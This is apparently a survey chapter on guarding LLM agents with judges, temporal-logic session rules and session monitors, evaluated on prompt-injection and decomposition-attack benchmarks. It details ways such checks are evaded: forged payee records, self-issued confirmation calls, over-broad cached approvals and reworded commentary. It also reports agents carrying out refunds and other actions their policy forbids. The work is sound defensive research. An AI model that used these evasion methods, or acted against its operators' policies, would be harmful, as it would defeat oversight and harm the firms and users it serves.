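Defenders can keep untrusted text away from the judge, as AgentBouncer and Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code do by withholding tool results. But the judge may need the withheld text. Seeing the contents of writes to .bashrc would have helped AgentBouncer's judge recognise the harmful writes, but in those attacks the attacker supplied the contents.

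Withholding text from the judge also works better against injection than against misuse, because a judge of user requests has to read the user's words, and in misuse the user is the attacker. GovTech tells the model in its policy to disregard framing, and the policy's fixed form leaves the model less room to drift from the question. In the test by Le and colleagues, this worked fairly well on attacks that an automated attacker had refined against chatbots. The test didn't cover attacks refined against the judge itself.

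*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses how to set a judge's threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of violations. The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker who can reword what the judge reads can break that assumption.

### Delay and cost

Judges are slower than blocklists. In the GovTech test, they took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds per prompt. Gemma took more than nine seconds per message on a laptop, which is acceptable for a log that someone reads later but not for a check that delays every call. AgentBouncer's model took 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048 per judgment. Its judgments added only $0.0036 to the cost of an average task but lengthened the task from 60 seconds to 108.

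AgentBouncer is practical because its list and its store of earlier verdicts reduce the number of operations sent to its model. Sending every operation would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task. The store is also risky because one approval can cover operations that the judge never checked. In one run, the judge approved a harmless read and extended the approval to everything in the same system directory, which later let an attack through.

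Gosmar and Dahl tried a similar arrangement in which the two most precise of their four patterns could flag a message without the model. Those two patterns flagged 89 of the 1,000 messages, and the results were identical to those of Gemma alone. The saving in model calls is modest, but the test shows that a few careful rules can run before a judge without the extra false alarms that all four patterns produced.

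### Why a harmless-looking step gives the judge nothing to detect

Suppose the office manager types "open the plumber's invoice from last week". An honest manager would type this before paying a bill, and so would a manager who had forged the invoice. The judge receives the same text in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a general form of this argument. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of items that the judge receives in harmless cases and $P_1$ the distribution in harmful ones, and let $A$ be the set of items it approves. Its recall is $1-P_1(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $1-P_0(A)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

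$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} = P_0(A) - P_1(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of items. If harmful and harmless steps look the same, TV is zero and recall can't exceed the false-positive rate. A judge that flags 1% of the honest managers will catch at most 1% of the dishonest ones. If one such request in a thousand comes from a fraudster, then at best one flag in a thousand will be correct, so the flags are no better than picking requests at random.

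A more capable model can choose a better set $A$, but it can't change $P_0$ or $P_1$, which depend on what people type and what the judge receives. Ray proves a related result, that no rule, combination of judges or software wrapped around them can achieve a better trade-off between misses and false blocks than the information they share allows.

In practice, requests from honest and dishonest managers usually differ a little. Suppose 12% of dishonest managers and 4% of honest ones ask for a supplier's full payment history at this stage, and nothing else separates the two groups. Then no judge's recall could exceed its false-positive rate by more than eight percentage points.

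Xu tested nine models on a different problem with the same structure. The models had to judge whether a personal detail that an assistant gave a customer, such as a delivery address, belonged to someone else. When the wrong detail looked as plausible as the right one, all nine performed at chance. When it was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, a 20-line program was right every time, but the models averaged only 61%. Telling them to check the type raised that average to about 84%, but they remained at chance on the cases that contained no clue. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so current ones may use visible clues better, but they would still be at chance where there are none.

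When the input contains no clue, a judge needs more information, because better instructions can only help it notice clues that are there. In the invoice case, the firm's record of the plumber's account would expose the forgery at the payment step, but the request to open the invoice would still look innocent.

A decomposition attack exploits this by splitting the task so that as many steps as possible look like harmless requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) lists some kinds of outside help that a defender could add, including later checks and permissions limited to a particular job. A judge may also catch the attack at its last step, if that step looks harmful by itself.

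Sometimes misuse isn't visible in any single step. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must not transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in a day. If the limit is £1,000, a third transfer of £400 to the same recipient in a day breaks it, but the call can be identical to the first. The judge would need the day's running total, which a simple counter can keep.

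## Rules conditioned on session history

A session-history rule checks each call against a fixed condition that depends on earlier events in the same session. One example is a limit on the running total of transfers that would catch a third £400 transfer, as long as all the transfers happen in one session.

### Events and state

The software first turns each tool call into a typed event, a short record of the kind of action and the values that the rules need. A bank's agent might have separate tools for sending money, paying a bill and scheduling a transfer. The software can record all three as "payment" events with a recipient and an amount, so the bank needs one rule instead of three.

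Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, assign types by looking for ordinary English words in tool names. They use five types of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, paying, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. A tool with "confirm" or "approve" in its name produces an approval event, and a tool that only reads produces no event.

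This method takes little compute but can easily mislabel tools. The list of approval words originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack", so the software treated 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals. Each one turned off the rules for the rest of its run. The team noticed this and a similar error after the first results and corrected both. The automatic type exactly matched the team's hand label for 47 of 54 tool names.

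The software also has to remember what has happened. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write the state of a session as

$$s = (\eta, \kappa, \rho)$$

where $\eta$ is the list of events so far, $\kappa$ holds facts such as the caller's identity, and $\rho$ is a set of counters, such as the number of transfers. Their system, ContrAgent, doesn't reread the whole list at every step. For each rule it stores only what the rest of the session still has to satisfy, so a check takes no longer at the thousandth call than at the tenth.

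Finally, ContrAgent tests the proposed call before the tool runs, with the counters updated as if the call had gone ahead. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and undoes the update, so a blocked payment doesn't count towards the total. In one test on a laptop, the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call, while the language-model judges in the previous section took seconds. The same trace also always gets the same verdict.

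### Four kinds of policy

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies by what the verdict depends on. An action-local policy depends only on the current call. A cap on refunds, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example, could flag any call that meets the condition

$$\text{refund}(x) \wedge x > 42$$

In words, flag any refund of more than $42. This needs no memory, so it isn't a session-history rule.

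A relational policy depends on data from earlier in the session. The payee rule flags a call if

$$\text{transfer}(p) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{known\_payee}(p)$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some point up to now" and $\neg$ means "not". In words, flag a transfer to account *p* if *p* has not appeared in the session as a known payee. An account becomes known when it appears in the sender or recipient field of an account record. The letter *p* has to stand for the same account in both halves, since otherwise a record of a payment to the electricity company would make every account acceptable.

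A metric policy depends on elapsed time:

$$\text{export}(o) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge_{[0,24]}\,\text{consent}(o)$$

The rule flags an export of item *o* unless someone consented to it within the last 24 hours. The benchmark traces have no clock times, so the team wrote its own log to test the rule. In that log, consent came at hour 0 and exports followed at hours 12 and 48. The rule flagged only the export at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it did not flag an export at hour 60. This test therefore shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but not how much misuse the rule would detect.

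A content-semantic policy depends on the meaning of free text, such as whether an email gives dangerous advice, and typed events don't contain that meaning. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled records of agent behaviour in which most of the harm lies in what the text means, the general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random.

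Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that all three formulas can be written as ordinary code. They use a formal language, metric first-order temporal logic, because it lets a rule writer state a rule in one line and have an existing program, MonPoly, check it against the events. An auditor can then read the rule without reading the code that applies it.

### Two payments with the same three calls

Two runs show what the payee rule adds. In both, an agent with access to a bank account reads the inbox, looks up past transactions, and sends money.

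In the honest run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice. The user has dealt with this supplier before, so the transaction lookup returns the supplier's account number, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, the inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the agent pays an account whose number appears only in the email.

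A rule that checks only the final call can't reliably separate the two, since each is a transfer to an account number. The payee rule passes the first and flags the second. It would also flag the office manager's forged invoice, because the new account appears in the invoice but not in the firm's past transactions. The rule applies the same check whether the manager or a stranger wrote the document, so it should work against misuse as well as prompt injection.

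Like a list of approved accounts, the rule raises false alarms on payments to honest new suppliers. It saves the firm from keeping a separate list, but it depends on what the agent looks up. If the agent pays an old supplier without first checking past transactions, the account doesn't appear in the session history, and the rule raises a false alarm.

### What the general rules detected

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, without running any agent. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. The others came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

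They began with five general rules, one for each type of risky action. Each flags the action unless an approval came earlier in the run. For deletions and similar actions, the condition is

$$\text{destructive}(a) \wedge \neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)$$

In the main AgentDojo test, the agent used GPT-4o and carried out the attacker's goal in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs. The rules flagged 1,354 of those 1,931 runs (70.1%) and 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). They also wrongly flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). STAC contains only attacks, so it provides no false-positive rate.

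On this data, these rules hardly depend on session history. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action the agent proposes, and no run contains an approval event. The "unless" part of each rule therefore never applies. Each rule flags every deletion, payment or outgoing message it recognises, and a list of forbidden words in tool names would give the same verdicts.

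In the banking runs, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 benign runs, because people ask a banking agent to move money. In the travel runs, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

On STAC, nearly all the chains that the rules missed ended in an action outside the five types, such as a calendar change. The 71.8% therefore mostly measures how many STAC attacks end in a type of action on the team's list. MonPoly and two other checking programs flagged the same 347 chains, which is good evidence that the software works but little evidence that the rules are good.

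Recording approvals would help, but only if the rule checks who gave them. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion", and deleted the entry. The general rule accepted that call as confirmation and did not flag the chain. This was a miss, since every STAC chain is an attack. The rule doesn't check who confirmed the deletion, and in this chain the agent made the call itself.

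### What the payee rule changed

The next test replaced the general payment rule with the payee rule in the banking runs. In the office runs, a similar rule flagged an email only if its recipient hadn't appeared as a contact in an earlier tool result.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | 95% interval for benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 26.7% to 62.9% |
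| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 11.5% to 43.4% |
| Office: any outgoing message or share | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 7.6% to 28.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 4.7% to 23.0% |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections. That is a good tradeoff, but the false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs. The drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a difference of five runs, and the true rate with the rule could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to more than 40%.

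For a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs by many different models. The payee rule removed the flag from 75 runs and added none, a difference they report as highly significant. But the payee rule is the payment rule with an extra condition, so it could not have added any flags. The useful result is the size of the reduction, about 11 percentage points. The models also worked through the same small set of tasks, so the 700 runs provide much less evidence than 700 separate tasks would.

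A firm would probably run several rules at once, so improving one of them helps less. With both new rules running alongside the other general rules, the share of benign runs with at least one flag fell only from 29.0% to 24.2% across all four kinds of work. A run that no longer triggered the payment rule often triggered another. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to choose runs for human review rather than to block calls, which seems right at these rates.

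In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule raised a flag before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first flag came at the final call, and in 29.9% there was no flag. On STAC, only 11.8% of chains got a flag before the last step, and 61.5% got their first flag at the last step.

The early flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because the general rules flag any risky type of action. Some of these flags may have been for something the user had legitimately asked for before the attack took effect. A flag at the final call is too late only if the system sends an alert for someone to read afterwards, rather than checking calls before they run. Because these are replays, they can't show what an agent would have done after a block.

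### When the history is false

A rule based on session history is only as reliable as the record of that history, some of which may come from the attacker. The first version of the payee rule accepted an account as known if it appeared in text formatted like an account record, without checking where the text came from.

Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each of the 403 attacked banking runs that the payee rule had flagged. The line presented the attacker's account as an existing payee, and the rule then passed 379 of the runs (94.0%). In the office runs, the same kind of line defeated the recipient rule in 201 of 203 cases (99.0%). An ordinary sentence that mentioned the account had no effect, because the software recognised only text in the format of a record. These were recordings in which the agent had already made the payment, so the added line didn't have to persuade the agent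 of anything.

The obvious repair would be to trust only tool results. But the recipient rule already did that, and it failed in 99.0% of cases, because the planted line was made to look like a tool result. The repair that worked ties each value to a request:

$$\text{known}(p) \leftrightarrow \blacklozenge\,(\text{lookup}(t) \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{result}(t,p))$$

where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". In words, an account is known only if the agent made a lookup and the account was in the answer to that lookup. A planted message doesn't answer any lookup, so it no longer counts. With this change, none of the planted lines changed a verdict, and the rule still flagged the same number of attacks and the same six benign runs.

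The two versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one of them was nearly useless against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The repair doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge both a lookup and its answer, or who controls the tool that the agent queries. It also accepts whatever a genuine lookup returns. If the office manager can edit the firm's supplier records, the agent may find the wrong account there and treat it as known.

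Kekatos and colleagues propose three more conditions that would narrow this gap. A trusted contact would have to predate the session, an approval would have to name the exact payee and amount, and any new payee would need explicit confirmation. They couldn't test these conditions because the recorded runs lack the necessary information. To guard against misuse, the confirmation would also have to come from someone other than the user.

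### Rules that check live agents

The replays show what a rule would have flagged. Other researchers have run agents with the rules switched on, so that a blocked agent could try something else.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is still producing it. Its rules use words such as "before" and "after". One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A program called a solver checks whether the session could still satisfy the rules if the call went ahead. If not, the model discards the call and writes another. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internal probabilities for Agent-C to back up partway through a call, so it requests a new call from scratch.

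Rules in Agent-C can also use the company's records. In one test case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still tried to send the refund. When the case was run with Agent-C, the software compared the requested account with the original payment method on the order, which might never have appeared in the session. The agent then refused and passed the case to a human.

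This is one of 34 cases, 17 for a shop and 17 for an airline, in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Such direct tests of misuse are rare in this literature. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of the shop cases and GPT-5 did so in 3.9%. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any case. Kamath and colleagues also report that agents with Agent-C followed the policy 100% of the time, but Agent-C is built to block any call that breaks the policy as they encoded it. The absence of harm is better evidence because they listed the harmful actions separately for each case. Still, zero failures in 17 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

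Agent-C didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 80.5% of ordinary shop tasks with it and 76.5% without it. But it did slow the agents down, and with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with a language-model judge on SOPBench, a test in which customer-service agents must follow a company's written procedures. Some requests are allowed and others are not. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

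| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures added to the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. The gap between ContrAgent and the agent that had the procedures in its prompt was widest for long procedures. When a task had ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them.

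The comparison favours ContrAgent in one respect, because the team compiled its rules from SOPBench's procedures, which are already written as structured conditions. The test therefore shows how well software can enforce a policy already spelled out in full. Company policies are often vaguer, and a judge may handle vague wording better. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

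ContrAgent also had few false alarms on AgentDojo. In a replay of GPT-4o's runs, it cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% and blocked only one benign task that the agent would otherwise have completed. The payee rule did much worse, with six false alarms in 25 runs, but the comparison favors ContrAgent because its list of acceptable recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solution to each task. A deployed agent has no reference solution for a user's request.

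*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice when it blocks a tool call. In the paper's example, a company's travel rules require an agent to check the distance before booking anything, forbid flights of under 500 km, and allow business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and tells it to check. If the agent tries to finish without booking anything, MENTOR reminds it that it still has to make a booking.

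Advice matters because an agent that learns only that a call failed may keep repeating it. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini followed the rules in all five attempts on 62% of tasks without MENTOR and on 77% with it. But the tasks test whether honest agents follow procedures and include no attackers, so the results provide little evidence about misuse. Advice on the missing step could even help a dishonest user.

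MENTOR also uses a language model, which reads the user's request and some tool results and turns them into the facts that the rules test, such as whether a trip is urgent. This lets the rules cover things that a keyword can't capture, but the verdict depends on whether the model read the text correctly. A user's false claim that a trip is urgent would presumably satisfy the rule.

### A design based on attack stages

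*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes how an attack usually unfolds, whereas the rules so far describe what an agent must do before a particular action. The system would sit between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. It would assign each tool call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems), and exfiltration (taking data out).

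Calls aren't labelled with a stage, so ChainWatch would infer the most plausible stages with a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observations. Each call would be described by 20 numbers, covering features such as the type of tool, the sensitivity of the data and the time since the last call. Five fixed rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious progress through the stages. One would block a call that sends out sensitive data within five calls of the agent reading it, and another would raise a warning if the session jumped ahead by two or more stages.

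Nobody has tested ChainWatch, which Narayan and colleagues describe as a design specification. They support it by walking through five attacks from the literature and saying which rules would fire. They chose the values for each call by hand and haven't estimated the model's probabilities from data. The walk-throughs include no benign sessions, so they can't show how often the rules would fire on legitimate work.

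These rules may flag legitimate work fairly often. In the first scenario, the agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money to it. An honest agent would do the same when paying a new supplier for the first time. Narayan and colleagues expect that one rule, on sensitive data moving between servers, could flag legitimate work that uses several services. In another scenario, the only rule that fires should produce a warning, but the text reports a critical alert. A working program would have exposed this error immediately.

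### Who writes the rules, and what they miss

Someone has to decide which sequences the rules forbid. The researchers who tested Agent-C translated the shop's and airline's policies into rules by hand. For ContrAgent, a language model drafted the rules, and people inspected them before use. Each draft rule came with a translation back into English, so reviewers who couldn't read the formal notation could compare that translation with the original policy.

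MENTOR automates more of the work. One language model translates the manual into rules, another writes sample sessions and labels them as compliant or not, and a program lists where the rules and labels disagree. The models then revise their work until the rules and labels match or the attempts run out. Anand and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove the rules correct, because both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The results also got worse when a weaker model did the translation.

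Session-history rules probably fail most often because a rule is missing. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs, and their rules caught 75.1% of them. To find out why the rest got through, they corrected the most important fact the rules rely on, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, but recall rose only to 75.4%. The software was reading the events accurately, and the remaining quarter got through because no rule covered what had gone wrong. For 19 of the 23 models that produced the runs, the rules raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

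The choice of rules can greatly affect how many unsafe cases are found. On the same R-Judge records where the five general rules found 23.6% of the unsafe cases, ContrAgent found 87.0%, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. Its rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks, and it can also search text for patterns. A firm that knows exactly what it wants to prevent might do almost as well, but the result is weak evidence about misuse that the rule writers haven't thought of.

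Even good rules can't flag an attack that doesn't break them. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others caused harm through the text of its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values.

A broken rule isn't necessarily misuse. In tests of customer-service agents, the written policies forbade an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97% to 99% of the tasks it otherwise completed successfully. An organisation that treated every broken rule as a sign of a malicious user would have suspected nearly all the customers in those tasks. It would need to separate rules about good procedure from rules that an honest user has little reason to break.

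The payee rule belongs in the second group, and it would catch the manager's forged invoice. But suppose he instead agrees with the real plumber to inflate the bill and split the extra money. The account is known, the lookup is genuine, and the amount may be under the firm's limit. The only clue in the session might be that the invoice describes far more work than the plumber's earlier messages do, and a detector has to read the text to notice that.

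## Classifiers and language models that read the whole session

If the manager and the real plumber inflate a bill together, they break none of the rules in the previous section. A session monitor might still catch them because it can read the text. For example, a language model given the whole trace could detect that the plumber's earlier messages describe a dripping tap while the invoice charges for a new boiler, even without a specific rule for that mismatch.

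### How a monitor differs from a rule

A session monitor repeatedly turns the session so far into a suspicion score. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, write the score as

$$r_t = f(g(S_{1:t}))$$

where $S_{1:t}$ is the session up to step *t*, $g$ extracts information from it, and $f$ turns that information into a number. In their system, $g$ computes 42 numbers and $f$ is a small trained classifier. A language-model monitor does both jobs at once by reading the transcript. Yu and colleagues set two thresholds instead of one, so that a middling score restricts the agent's tools or asks for confirmation and a high score blocks the action.

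The main advantage of a monitor over fixed rules is that it doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of harm. Missing rules accounted for nearly all the unsafe runs that ContrAgent failed to catch, as described in the previous section.

An operator who uses these methods instead of rules gives up a clear explanation. When a call breaks the payee rule, the operator knows it was flagged because the account was unknown. A language model can write a few sentences of reasoning, but its score can change when it reads the same session again. A trained classifier usually gives the same score each time, but that score combines dozens of numbers, which makes it hard to explain.

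*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a monitor with and without its running record of the session. Of 80 violations that came from the combined effect of several steps, the monitor caught 69 with the record and 16 without it. Removing the record reduced false alerts only from 5 to 3 in 120 cases.

### The first sequential monitors

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed an early monitor for this problem in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor estimates after each request how likely the user's requests so far are to serve a harmful goal, and stops the session once that probability passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as the monitor. A small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in its prompt did better than models built for long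 reasoning, and cost much less.

Their dataset contains only the user's requests, so it doesn't show what an agent did in response. They also counted a flag as correct at any point up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the first request in an attack would have received full credit.

### A benchmark of 6,200 sessions

Pramod and colleagues turned those requests into complete sessions. They started with 582 harmful sets of requests, typically about seven per set, and 583 harmless sets. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, played the agent and invented the results of its tool calls, so no real tool ran. The researchers then made a harder version of each harmful session by mixing in unrelated harmless requests. They also added 2,828 injection sessions based on AgentDojo runs and 1,644 sessions that end with the agent refusing, which brought the total to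 about 6,200 sessions.

They tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompted language models and three were guard models. Four of the prompted monitors show the main differences:

- The one-message judge sees only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The intent monitor reads the full history and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- The action monitor reads the same history but rates only what the agent is doing now.
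- The extract-and-evaluate monitor uses one model call to pick at least five quotations from the history. A second call scores the session from those quotations and the user's first message.

Each monitor scores messages from 1 to 10, and the session's score is its highest message score. Each score is the average of five samples.

They report two main measures of accuracy. AUC, the chance that a harmful session outscores a benign one, is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. With $s_h$ and $s_b$ as the two scores and ties counting as half, it is

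$$\text{AUC} = P(s_h > s_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_h = s_b)$$

If two harmful sessions score 9 and 6 and two benign ones score 7 and 3, the harmful session scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one, so Pramod and colleagues also report recall at the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 10% of benign sessions.

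| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: recall | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message judge | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.921 | 0.815 |
| Intent monitor, full history | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Action monitor, full history | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

With Gemma as the monitor, reading the full history cut the share of decomposition-attack sessions it missed from about 22% to 4%. The intent monitor also had a higher AUC than the one-message judge on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. Mixing in harmless requests helped the attacker very little, lowering Gemma's recall by one to five percentage points.

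The intent monitor failed on injection because every injection session contains a planted instruction, even the benign ones, where the agent ignores it. It reacted to the instruction itself and gave the maximum score to 63% of the benign sessions. The action monitor read the same history but could distinguish an agent that obeyed the instruction from one that continued its work. Judging the action lowered AUC on decomposition by only 0.008, so it seems the better default for a monitor that has to handle both kinds of attack.

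A false-positive rate of 10% is high for real use. Snowflake monitors about 18,000 traces a day, so this rate would produce about 1,800 false alarms daily. Pramod and colleagues also looked at a limit of 2%, at which five of the six combinations of the first three monitors with the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold on Gemma. Too many benign sessions had the highest possible score, so even the strictest threshold flagged them.

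The guard models did fairly well on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 with its own list of harms and 0.928 with a list written for the benchmark, but its AUC on injection attacks was about 0.80 with either list. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It distinguishes harmful content, which appears directly in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, where an action doesn't fit the authorisation or instructions behind it. Most guard models learned from examples of harmful messages. Many decomposition attacks eventually produce such messages, but an injected instruction to send an email may contain nothing offensive.

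### When a flag comes at a useful time

AUC and recall give a monitor the same credit for a flag at the start of a session as for one after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window,

$$W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$$

where $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful in itself. They then find the message in which the agent commits to the attacker's overall goal, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the first tool call from that point on. A monitor gets credit for a harmful session only if its first flag falls inside the window.

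In one session of 72 messages, the user leads the agent step by step towards stealing a company's financial data. At message 14, the agent drafts a phishing email, which is classed as preparation in the benchmark. The window in which a flag counts opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email to staff. The agent then collects passwords from the replies and logs in as an employee. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the stolen data out, so a flag at message 14 or message 71 doesn't count.

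On decomposition attacks, the extract-and-evaluate monitor had the highest credit on Gemma, at 0.495. On Qwen3.6 27B, the other model that ran all 14 prompts, the best result for any monitor was 0.538. So a monitor can flag more than 90% of harmful sessions but place its first flag inside the window only about half the time.

Nearly all the other flags came too early. The next table shows where the first flag fell when the researchers set each threshold beforehand using separate benign sessions, as an operator would have to do. The last column gives the credit at the most favourable threshold, which they could find only by looking at the test results.

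| Monitor | Too early | Inside the window | Too late | Never | Credit at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message judge | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 0.334 |
| Intent monitor | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 0.166 |
| Action monitor | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 0.433 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 0.495 |

With thresholds fixed in advance, the action monitor caught many more attacks than the one-message judge but timed its flags worse. The researchers repeated the procedure with 500 random choices of the separate set and found the same reversal on average.

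Some of the early flags occur because the window always opens on an agent message, while the intent monitor also scores user messages and often flags the request just before the agent acts on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on agent messages, the monitor's best credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410.

Most of the remaining early flags seem to fall on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them, and 18 came at steps such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials. In two cases the agent was already doing something harmful and the label was late. The other one had no harmful content before it. When the researchers started the window four messages earlier, the best credit for extract-and-evaluate rose from 0.495 to 0.633.

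Low timing credit therefore doesn't mean the monitors missed the attacks. Most security teams would want to know that an agent was drafting a phishing email. But the draft may be for staff training, so ending the session is harder to justify than asking a colleague to review it. An early flag is probably more useful for closer monitoring than for blocking.

*DreamGuard* (2026) measures timing by whether a guard steps in before the first hazardous action, and its system scored 96.3% on one set of tests. That score can't be compared directly with the credit in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, because the benchmark's harm window also sets an earliest acceptable point for stepping in.

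### Sessions in which the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. They copied 548 harmful sessions up to a chosen point and added a message in which the agent refuses to continue. In one version, the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step, so it does nothing the benchmark counts as harmful.

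With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign sessions, the one-message judge on Gemma flagged 28% of these refused sessions, the action monitor 47%, and the intent monitor about 95%. The intent monitor scored the refusals themselves 9.3 out of 10 on average. A refusal typically names the fraud or theft that the agent has recognised, and the monitor apparently treated this as confirmation of the user's intent. The action monitor scored the refusals 1, so all its flags came from earlier messages.

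Pramod and colleagues count all of these flags as false positives. That makes sense if a flag is meant to stop a harmful action, but less sense if the aim is to find people who misuse agents, because the user in a refused session asked for something harmful. An organisation might want to know about an employee who asked an agent to help him steal data, even if the agent refused. It would need enough reviewers for these cases, because the 10% limit doesn't include them.

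### Limits of the synthetic sessions

The results depend heavily on Gemma, which wrote every agent message and tool result and was given the harmful goal. This could have made the agent's actions more revealing than they would be in practice. When the researchers regenerated 50 harmful sessions without giving Gemma the goal, the intent monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. This suggests that giving Gemma the goal made little difference, but there could still be other clues that come from one model writing both the agent messages and the tool results.

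The timing labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the message that starts each window in the decomposition attacks, and a model from another company chose the same message in only 27 of 40 sessions. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful sessions, and the researchers left those 105 out of the recall and timing figures.

In a small test of deliberate evasion, Gemma reworded the agent's commentary in 40 decomposition sessions that a monitor had caught. The rewording caused the intent monitor to miss two sessions and the action monitor to miss at most one. But the test left the tool calls unchanged, and a real attacker could choose requests that lead to different ones.

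### A fast classifier built on session features

Yu and colleagues built a classifier that uses 42 features and no language model. They borrowed the idea from payment-fraud systems, which combine many weak signals, such as a new device or a burst of transactions. The features fall into five groups: the current prompt, the session so far, the proposed tool, the surrounding content, and the trajectory. The trajectory features include the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient is new, and how many turns separate reading a sensitive file from sending something outside.

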